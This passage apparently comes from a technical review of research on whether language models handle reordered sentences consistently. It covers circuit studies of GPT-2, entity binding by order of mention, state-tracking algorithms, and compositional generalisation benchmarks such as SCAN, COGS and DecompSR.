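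GPT-2 processes the two orders of the first two names differently, even on the original prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that GPT-2 answered correctly. The circuits fell into two distinct groups, one for each order.

Many components were the same in both groups, but one of the main name movers received very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark Kelly with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which the name mover uses to find Kelly. When the right name comes first, this signal cannot identify it, and the name mover relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these labels, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. But *Automatically Identifying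 Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already found, with a different method, that GPT-2 uses a feature for the second of two consecutive names when the right name comes second.

GPT-2 therefore succeeds on the two orderings for partly the same reason. The heads that suppress the repeated name work in both, but some of the signals that identify the right name work in only one. In principle, damaging those signals could make GPT-2 fail on one ordering and still succeed on the other.

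### Finding a fact by its order of mention

GPT-2 can find the right name by detecting which one is repeated, but many questions can't be answered this way. To answer "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. What does Bob eat?", a model has to track which person eats which food.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give the two members of each pair the same internal tag. If a text pairs Alice with an apple and Bob with a pear, Alice and the apple would share one tag, and Bob and the pear another. When asked which food goes with Bob, the model would look for the food with Bob's tag. As evidence, they exchanged the positions of two items' internal representations and found that the model still matched each item with its original partner.

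The tags may record the order in which items appear. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a part of the model's internal activity that mainly encodes whether an item came first, second and so on. Changing this activity affected which items the model linked. A tag could therefore come from an item's place in the text and still stay with the item when researchers move its representation.

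In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (October 2026), Zhou studied how a model represents the question. Zhou gave models a list of facts and recorded their internal state, a long list of numbers, just before they answered. Changing the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats changed this state. Zhou averaged the change over many lists of facts and compared this average with the changes for new names.

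The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Zhou then reversed the list to "Bob eats the pear. Alice eats the apple," which keeps the same words and the same answers. If the model represented the question by the person's name, changing the name from Alice to Bob should still move the state in the same direction. If it represented the question by the fact's position in the list, the direction should reverse, because the change now goes from the second fact to the first.

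| Model | Similarity with new names | Similarity after reversing the facts | Answers redirected to the chosen fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | −0.93 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.88 | −0.82 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | −0.85 | 36.2 |

The direction stayed nearly the same for new names and reversed when the facts were reversed. Eleven other models showed the same pattern, though the weakest reversal was only −0.44. Zhou concludes that models find a stated fact by its order of mention.

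The last column of the table comes from a test of whether the models use this information. For example, a new list might begin "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", with a question about Petra. Zhou kept the question the same but shifted the model's state by the average difference between the first fact and the second. If the model uses order of mention, it should now answer "amaranth". With lists of four facts, the shift produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases for Qwen but only 36.2% for Llama. Random shifts of the same size almost never did.

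Another test separated the order of the facts from the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, when the question was about the person in Carol's position, the state was closer to the usual state for the second fact than to the usual state for the third in at least 96% of cases.

The position shortcut always picks the same place in the list, whereas these models first use the question to find where the relevant fact is. The answer can therefore stay correct when the facts change places. The same method works for any names, which could explain why success carries over between orderings.

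A fact's position in a list cannot distinguish "Alice loves Bob" from "Bob loves Alice", because each is a single fact. Zhou found that when models were asked about lists of such facts, their internal state depended on both the fact's position and the role being asked about (the person who loves or the person loved). The average states for each combination of position and role accounted for 82% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. This is close to binding names to roles, but Zhou did not measure how often the models answered correctly for both versions of a sentence.

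With this method, a model may handle some orderings of a long list better than others. In longer lists, the internal states for later facts are closer together, and Zhou found it easiest to redirect answers to the first fact. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) likewise found that in nine models, position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, where the models rely more on the paired word itself or on a direct link to the answer.

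Models may also change methods during training. Early in OLMo-2-7B's training, the similarity after reversing the facts was +0.98, which suggests that the model represented questions by name. Later the similarity was −0.61, but the model still answered only about half the questions correctly, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

### Two ways to track a series of swaps

A highly accurate model can also contain a component that ignores order. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small models on puzzles in which letters stand for elements of a mathematical group. A puzzle might include the fact "ck = f" and leave "kc" for the model to complete. The two answers are the same in some groups but can differ in others. When the exact fact was missing, one attention head attended to the reversed fact and copied its answer. It raised the score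 of the letter it attended to more than 97% of the time, even when that letter was wrong. The model as a whole still reached near-perfect accuracy on long lists of facts.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task that always requires tracking order. They trained models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to give the order of the objects after each step.

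In the three-object version of the task, the answer depends on the order of the swaps. If the objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB.

The models learned one of two algorithms:

- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combines the results in the same way. The first round covers two steps, the next covers four and the next eight, so seven rounds are enough for 100 steps.
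- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, a property called parity. With three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. The model then uses a process similar to the associative algorithm to choose among the other three.

Parity is useful because it is easy to calculate, but it does not depend on the order of the swaps. In the example above, BCA and CAB both result from two swaps, so they have the same parity. Like a bag of words in a sentence test, parity narrows down the answer but does not determine the ordering.

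To identify the algorithm each model used, Li and colleagues trained simple programs to read the parity or the final order from the model's internal numbers at each layer. In models that used the parity-associative algorithm, these programs could read the parity from early layers. This showed only that the information was present, so the researchers also replaced parts of the model's internal activity and checked which replacements changed the answer.

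Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. Models with the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than those with the parity-associative algorithm. The parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer gave the right final order, and parity doesn't depend on the order of the swaps.

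The difference between the two kinds of model appeared only when Li and colleagues tested longer sequences and scored parity and the full order separately. On short sequences alone, both kinds would have scored nearly the same, and a test of only parity would have made the parity-associative models look better than they were.

A model's architecture and starting weights mainly determined which algorithm it learned, but sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the result. The researchers could also lead a model to learn the parity-associative algorithm by first training it to predict parity. They do not know whether language models use either algorithm to follow events in ordinary text.

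### What a circuit leaves unexplained

Studying a model's internal workings can help researchers predict failures that an ordinary test would miss. Because GPT-2's circuit detects repetition, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors when both names were repeated, and it did. They acknowledge that someone could have found the same prompts without knowing the circuit. Such studies are more distinctive for the evidence they provide about causes. If changing a shared component changes the answers to both orderings, that is stronger evidence of a common rule than two correct answers are.

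But a circuit that reproduces a model's correct answers may not explain its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts that included both orders of the first two names, and the model chose the wrong name on 884 of them. The published circuit made the same choice as GPT-2 on about 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong; on the rest, the circuit chose the right name.

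Zhang and colleagues restored 63 connections between attention heads and word positions to find what the circuit was missing. On a new set of prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75.1% of GPT-2's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with GPT-2's correct answers fell by only 0.4 points.

The restored parts carried information that should not affect the answer, such as which object the person receives. Of the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, 107 disappeared when the researchers replaced its information about the object, such as "bone", with information about "snack". In other cases, early processing of the right name made that name harder for later heads to retrieve. In one example, this made GPT-2 favour Vanessa over Katie, the right answer. Katie also caused many failures in Mehta's run. GPT-2 thus has a fairly general method for finding the right name, but particular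 words can interfere with it.

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for one circuit on a mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found worked well on both tasks, although circuits found on either task alone failed on the other. A circuit that reproduces a model's answers therefore may not be one general rule.

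Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. For the task of choosing the right name, they did so in 3 of 21. In most of the other pairs, only one circuit worked on both variants, which may mean the mechanisms overlap.

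The most detailed circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, they found that some of the heads with the most direct effect on the answer attended to neither name. Zhou's study covers models with up to 32 billion weights, but it describes only one step in answering a question. No known account explains both why a current frontier model succeeds on one ordering and why it fails on another.

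## How reordering tests compare with tests on unseen combinations

An experimenter can find out whether a model follows a general rule by tracing its circuits, or by training a network from scratch and controlling what it learns from. In the standard test of compositional generalisation, the experimenter trains a network on some combinations of parts and reports its average accuracy on combinations held out of training.

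Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, set out two requirements for tests on unseen combinations: no combination may occur in both the training data and the test, and every part in the test must occur somewhere in training. For example, "walk", "run" and "jump" can each combine with "twice" or "thrice", which gives six commands. A network could train on five of them and then be tested on "jump thrice". Both words occur in its training data, so it can work out the answer if it has learned what each one contributes.

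### SCAN

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It has 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump, then walk three times. The word "after" reverses the order of the actions, so "walk after jump" means jump and then walk, and its reordering, "jump after walk", means walk and then jump. SCAN therefore contains many sets of reorderings, but models are usually scored on each command separately.

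Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test data in three ways, called splits:

- The random split holds out commands at random.
- The length split holds out the commands with the longest sequences of actions.
- The "add jump" split includes "jump" in training only as a command by itself. The test has commands such as "jump twice", while training includes the same patterns with other verbs.

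*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the recurrent networks of the time, which read a sentence one word at a time, were almost perfect on the random split and did very poorly on the other two. Loula, Baroni and Lake added a further split in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). In this split, the training data include commands such as "walk right" and "jump around left", and the test data include "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably but still failed where they needed a systematic rule.

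Scores since these early results have depended heavily on the training method. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small two-layer transformers trained only on SCAN still get none of the "add jump" test commands right. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that GECA, a method that adds recombined examples to the training data, reached 82% on the "jump" and "around right" splits. GECA stayed below 52% on harder splits, designed to make the combinations in training and test as different as possible. MIRAGE, a system described in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN and got 99.6% of the commands right. Its training resembles the practice on many small languages that Lake and Baroni used in their later work with coloured discs.

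A model may score well on SCAN without being very systematic. Bastings and colleagues argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that the benchmark does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In Vegner and colleagues' summary of the argument, simple modelling tricks are enough to do well.

### PCFG SET and COGS

PCFG SET, the artificial task in *Compositionality decomposed*, requires a network to apply a series of operations to strings of symbols. In its systematicity split, the training data includes operations a and b but never a followed by b. Its productivity split trains the network on sequences of up to eight operations and tests it on sequences of nine or more.

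In COGS, the network has to convert English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 21 categories of test sentence, of which 18 put a familiar word into a familiar structure. For instance, a noun that was always a subject in training might appear as an object. The other three need a new structure, such as deeper nesting of clauses. SLOG, an extension of COGS, adds 17 more structural categories.

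The early COGS scores partly reflected the format of the answers. A revised version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that didn't affect their meaning. The same models then did much better on the new structures. Vegner and colleagues conclude that success or failure on COGS may come from accidental features of the data.

### Hadley's three levels

Hadley's levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to compare these benchmarks, depend on where each word occurred in training. Suppose a learner is trained on only three sentences: "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim". Each name occurs once as the lover and once as the loved one.

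A learner has weak systematicity if it can handle new combinations of words that all occupy familiar positions. "Mary loves John" is such a combination, because the training data contain Mary as a subject and John as an object. "John loves Jim" and "Jim loves Mary" are too. With this training set, the three held-out sentences are exactly the reorderings of the three training sentences.

Quasi-systematicity extends this to nested clauses. If the training data also include "Jim knows that John loves Mary", a quasi-systematic learner can handle "Jim knows that Mary loves John", because Mary has already appeared as a subject and John as an object in simple training sentences.

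Strong systematicity means handling a word in a position where it never occurred in training. For example, if "Jim loves Sue" is the only training sentence that contains "Sue", a strongly systematic learner can still handle "Sue loves Jim".

A pair of reorderings can therefore require either weak or strong systematicity, depending on the training data. If the learner has seen Sue only as the person who is loved, "Sue loves Jim" is the harder case, but someone testing the model cannot know this without access to its training data.

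Vegner and colleagues assign the benchmarks to these levels as follows:

| Test | Level required |
|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | Probably weak |
| SCAN, length split | At least quasi |
| SCAN, "add jump" split | Strong, but without nested clauses |
| PCFG SET, systematicity split | Weak |
| PCFG SET, productivity split | At least quasi, possibly strong in some cases |
| COGS and SLOG | Strong |

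The random split of SCAN is easy because its training and test commands overlap heavily. Even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98% of the commands, test commands without "and" or "after" still appeared in the training data an average of eight times each, mostly as part of longer commands. A network can do well on such a split without putting any word in a new position.

### Passing one test and failing the other

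The two kinds of test control different things and support different conclusions:

| | Held-out combinations | Sets of reorderings |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter controls | The training data | The tokens in each test set |
| Usual score | Average accuracy | All-correct score |
| What success supports | The network extends what it learned to new combinations | The model handles every tested arrangement of the same parts |
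| What success leaves open | Whether it handles the other arrangements of those parts | Whether it learned each arrangement separately |

A network can get every held-out combination right and still fail every set of reorderings. Suppose ten names occur only before "loves" in the training data and ten others only after it. They form 100 sentences, and the network trains on 80 of them. It could learn which names belong to lovers and ignore word order. It would then name the right lover in all 20 held-out sentences. If the experimenter reversed those sentences, the network would give the same names and be wrong every time, so its all-correct score on the 20 pairs of original and reversed sentences would be zero.

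Conversely, a network can pass reordering tests but fail on unseen combinations. Twenty names allow 380 sentences about one person loving another, which form 190 pairs of reorderings. A network that had stored all 380 with their answers would get every pair right. If it then stored "Sue loves John", where Sue is a new name, it would still have no answer for "Sue loves Mary" or any other new sentence about Sue.

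Both networks would fail a test that combined the two designs. The experimenter would hold out both orderings of some pairs, let each name appear in both positions elsewhere in training, and count a pair as correct only if the network got both held-out orderings right.

### When the held-out combination is a reordering

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used a design close to this one. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters, then tested them on new sequences of functions. In one set-up, each function replaced letters according to a random table. The networks that gave only the final answer were right on 90% to 100% of new strings when they had been trained on the sequence of functions. They got no answers right on new sequences of two to six functions.

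Pruthi and colleagues held out a random fifth of the sequences, so the reverse of a held-out two-function sequence was usually in the training data. Even after learning one order, these networks had no success on the other.

The same kind of network often did well with more natural functions, such as sorting the letters or shifting each one forward in the alphabet (a to b, and z back to a). This was mostly because different sequences of functions can produce the same result. For the string "dba", sorting gives "abd" and then shifting gives "bce", while shifting first gives "ecb" and then sorting gives "bce". The two orders differ only when the string contains a z. For "zb", sorting and then shifting gives "ca", while shifting and then sorting gives "ac".

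To measure how much this helped, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences of six functions that gave matching results on at least 1% of inputs. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence shared a group with a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence did. They found a similar effect when Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, predicted the output of computer programs. Further training helped substantially when it included different programs that computed the same functions, but only slightly when it didn't.

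In reordering tests too, if two orderings have the same answer, a model that has learned one may get the other right without working out how the order affects the answer. If the answers differ, getting both right is better evidence that the model can work this out.

Training networks to write out the result after each function made new combinations much easier for them. These networks were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length, but they too became less accurate when functions appeared in positions that were rare in training.

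### Models trained on web-scale text

Testing a model on unseen combinations requires knowing its training data. Large language models are trained on so much text that a supposedly new combination may already have appeared in it, a problem that Xu and colleagues call "combination leakage". Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to restrict claims of strong systematicity to networks they have trained themselves. They make the same point about Winoground, which works only with pretrained models whose training data is unknown.

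Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, trained translation models on up to 69 million pairs of English and Dutch sentences. They could not hold out combinations in the usual way, so they measured consistency. They joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. It often changed, although models trained on more data were more consistent. As with reordered answer options, a consistent answer can still be wrong. Some changes are also correct, since the translation of "dates" should depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about fruit or the calendar.

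Xu and colleagues show a model all 16 examples of a small task, so no combinations are held out, and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. Each input has four letters, and each letter determines four cells of a grid. A good program has a separate rule for each letter, while a poor one lists all 16 examples or gets them wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter determined a row of the grid, 27 when each determined a column and 1 when the cells were scattered at random. The rules were equally compositional in all three cases, so the model's ability to find them depended on how the cells were arranged.

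Nonce words, such as the invented roots in the Turkish and Finnish study, are a simpler safeguard. They guarantee that the exact string is new, though its pattern may be very familiar. But the model has to learn each word's meaning from the prompt, so a wrong answer may show only that it did not learn the word.

### Invented words for directions

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tests spatial reasoning with nonce words. Each problem describes where points lie on a grid, with one sentence per relation, and asks for the direction from one point to another. The number of steps is the number of relations the model has to chain together. There are eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

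In one version, McPheat and colleagues replaced the words for directions with invented ones. The prompt contained five example stories in the invented vocabulary, each followed by the same story in English. It included no translations of individual words, so the model had to match the invented words to English ones by comparing the stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented words | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented words |
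|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 83 | 38 |
| 5 | 29 | 14 | 65 | 34 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 52 | 26 |

McPheat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o cannot systematically understand and combine the new words. The one-step results suggest a narrower explanation. A one-step problem states a single relation, so the model has no relations to combine, yet most of the drop in scores already appears there. With invented words instead of English ones, o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 48 points lower on one-step problems and 45 points lower on two-step problems. Its main difficulty was probably learning what the words meant, and the results do not show that combining them was any harder than combining English ones.

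When the points had invented names and the directions were in English, both models did about as well as with ordinary names, so unfamiliar strings alone were not the cause. A name only has to identify the same point each time, but the meaning of a direction word affects the answer.

McPheat and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each story, which doesn't change the right answer. GPT-4o was less accurate on shuffled stories than on ordered ones. Like most such studies, theirs reports average accuracy but not how often the model solved the same story in every order. They tested the invented vocabulary only on GPT-4o and o4-mini, which much stronger models have since replaced.

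### Negation with examples in the prompt

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, begin with a pair of reorderings, "The cat didn't chase the dog" and "The dog didn't chase the cat", but their experiments test new combinations of words. They gave two small models ten solved examples and then a new sentence from a collection of reviews. The models had to find either the negation word, such as "not", or its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. Since the reviews might have been in the models' training data, Yanaka and Yamamoto required only that the combinations be absent from the examples in the prompt.

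The last column of the table shows the score of a simple rule, such as always answering "not" or treating everything from the negation word onwards as its scope. All figures are percentages.

| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
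| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Mark each token as inside (1) or outside (0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

The last four tasks need the same knowledge about the sentence, but Qwen's scores range from zero to 76%. If a model had to answer an item correctly in all four formats to get credit, both models would score zero. Even without the marking task, Qwen could score at most 32.6%. A model that can copy out the scope of "not" has already located it, so some of these failures must come from producing the answer in the required form. Average accuracy in any one format would have misrepresented what the model knew.

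Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for a reusable internal representation of each task. They averaged a model's internal activity over prompts with examples and inserted the average while the model processed a new sentence without examples. On sentences the model had previously got right, this reproduced up to about 90% of GPT-J's answers and 80% of Qwen's for finding the negation word, but at most about half for finding the scope. The higher figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because "not" is the right answer for nearly two-thirds of all the sentences, so activity that merely made the model output "not" would also score well.

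### Varied training data

These studies show that models fail on some combinations, but not what the models would have needed in order to learn them. To find out, Wold, Charpentier and Simon varied the training data in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025). They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joins two phrases with "and" or "after". In training commands with "and", one verb, say "jump", never occurred in the first phrase, but in the test it always did. For "after", the positions were reversed, so the networks saw "jump" in both positions during training, but never in the position tested with each joining word.

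Wold and colleagues then varied how evenly the eight verbs were spread over the second phrase, and measured this with entropy. If p(v) is the share of second phrases that contain verb v, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

If "jump" always fills the second phrase, its share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If "jump" and "walk" each fill it half the time, the entropy is −(½ × log₂ ½ + ½ × log₂ ½) = 1 bit. Four equally common verbs give 2 bits, and eight give the maximum of 3 bits. An uneven mix of all eight can also give 2 bits, for example if "jump" fills about 63% of the second phrases and each of the other seven verbs fills about 5%.

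All three standard types of network did poorly at low entropy and well at high entropy. Training the transformer on 3,000, 4,000 or 6,000 different commands made little difference, so variety mattered more than quantity. A network designed to treat all verbs as interchangeable succeeded at every entropy level, which shows that the task was solvable even with the least varied data.

Entropy alone does not determine accuracy. At 2 bits of entropy, the transformer was close to 100% accurate when all eight verbs appeared in the second phrase in unequal shares, but only about 80% accurate when only four appeared there, in equal shares. With four verbs, half of the test commands had a verb in the second phrase that never appeared there in training.

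The experiment by Wold and colleagues is largely a reordering test, although they do not describe it that way. Swapping the two phrases of the training command "walk twice and jump left" gives "jump left and walk twice", which is a test command. Each verb can form 21 different phrases, so at zero entropy there are 7 × 21 × 21 × 2 = 6,174 possible training commands. In one experiment, the networks trained on 6,000 of these, so they had seen the reordering of nearly every test command except those with "jump" in both phrases. Wold and colleagues still expected generalisation to be hardest in this condition. Seeing one ordering helped much less than seeing many different verbs in the same position.

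### The coverage principle

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why variety helps. They consider a learner that can only notice when two pieces of input have the same effect in the same context, and then swap them elsewhere. The coverage of a training set is everything this learner can reach from the training examples by making such swaps. Under the coverage principle, the training data do not determine the learner's answers to anything outside that coverage.

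Suppose that the question is always who does the loving, and the training data are:

- "Mary loves Jim" (answer: Mary)
- "Sue loves Jim" (answer: Sue)
- "Sue loves John" (answer: Sue)

The two sentences about Sue show that replacing "Jim" with "John" after the verb leaves the answer unchanged. Making the same replacement in "Mary loves Jim" gives "Mary loves John", so the learner can answer "Mary". But it cannot get "John loves Mary" by such replacements, because no training sentence has John as the lover. The coverage therefore includes only one of the two orderings, and this learner would have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds do not have.

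Chang and colleagues tested the principle on transformers that had to combine two random functions of 50 tokens. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at the chance level of 2% however long training continued. The networks learned an input inside the coverage sooner when more training examples supported the necessary exchange. A later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), reports that the data needed for nearly perfect accuracy grew with the number of tokens raised to the power 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as much data. Increasing the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights did not change this rate of growth.

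### Predicting success across reorderings

For small networks trained from scratch, these findings predict that success on one ordering should carry over to another when the training data show each word, or many similar words, in both positions. It should not carry over when a word has occurred in only one position and few other words have filled its new position. Wold and colleagues' results fit this prediction, as does the loss of accuracy that Pruthi and colleagues found when functions moved to positions that were rare in training.

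The prediction is less certain for large language models, because the coverage principle applies only to learners that have no other way to generalise. Chang and colleagues suggest that a learner might also generalise by recognising a general property of a function, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or by reusing one operation in several positions. A model that copies whichever name comes before "loves" can correctly name Sue as the lover in "Sue loves Jim" even if it was never trained on a sentence with Sue in that position. The method Zhou found for locating a fact by its order of mention also works for names that are new to that position.

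By contrast, Chang and colleagues' principle predicts the reversal curse, where a model has to recall the fact from training, because a fact stated in one direction does not by itself support any exchange that leads to the other.

A researcher could test the prediction on a model whose training text is public by counting how often each name occurs as the doer and as the receiver of an action, then comparing those counts with the model's all-correct scores. A researcher could also introduce made-up names in the prompt, some in both roles and others in only one, and then test both orderings of each pair. None of the studies described here did either, so they do not show how much a large model's success across reorderings depends on the positions in which it has seen each word.
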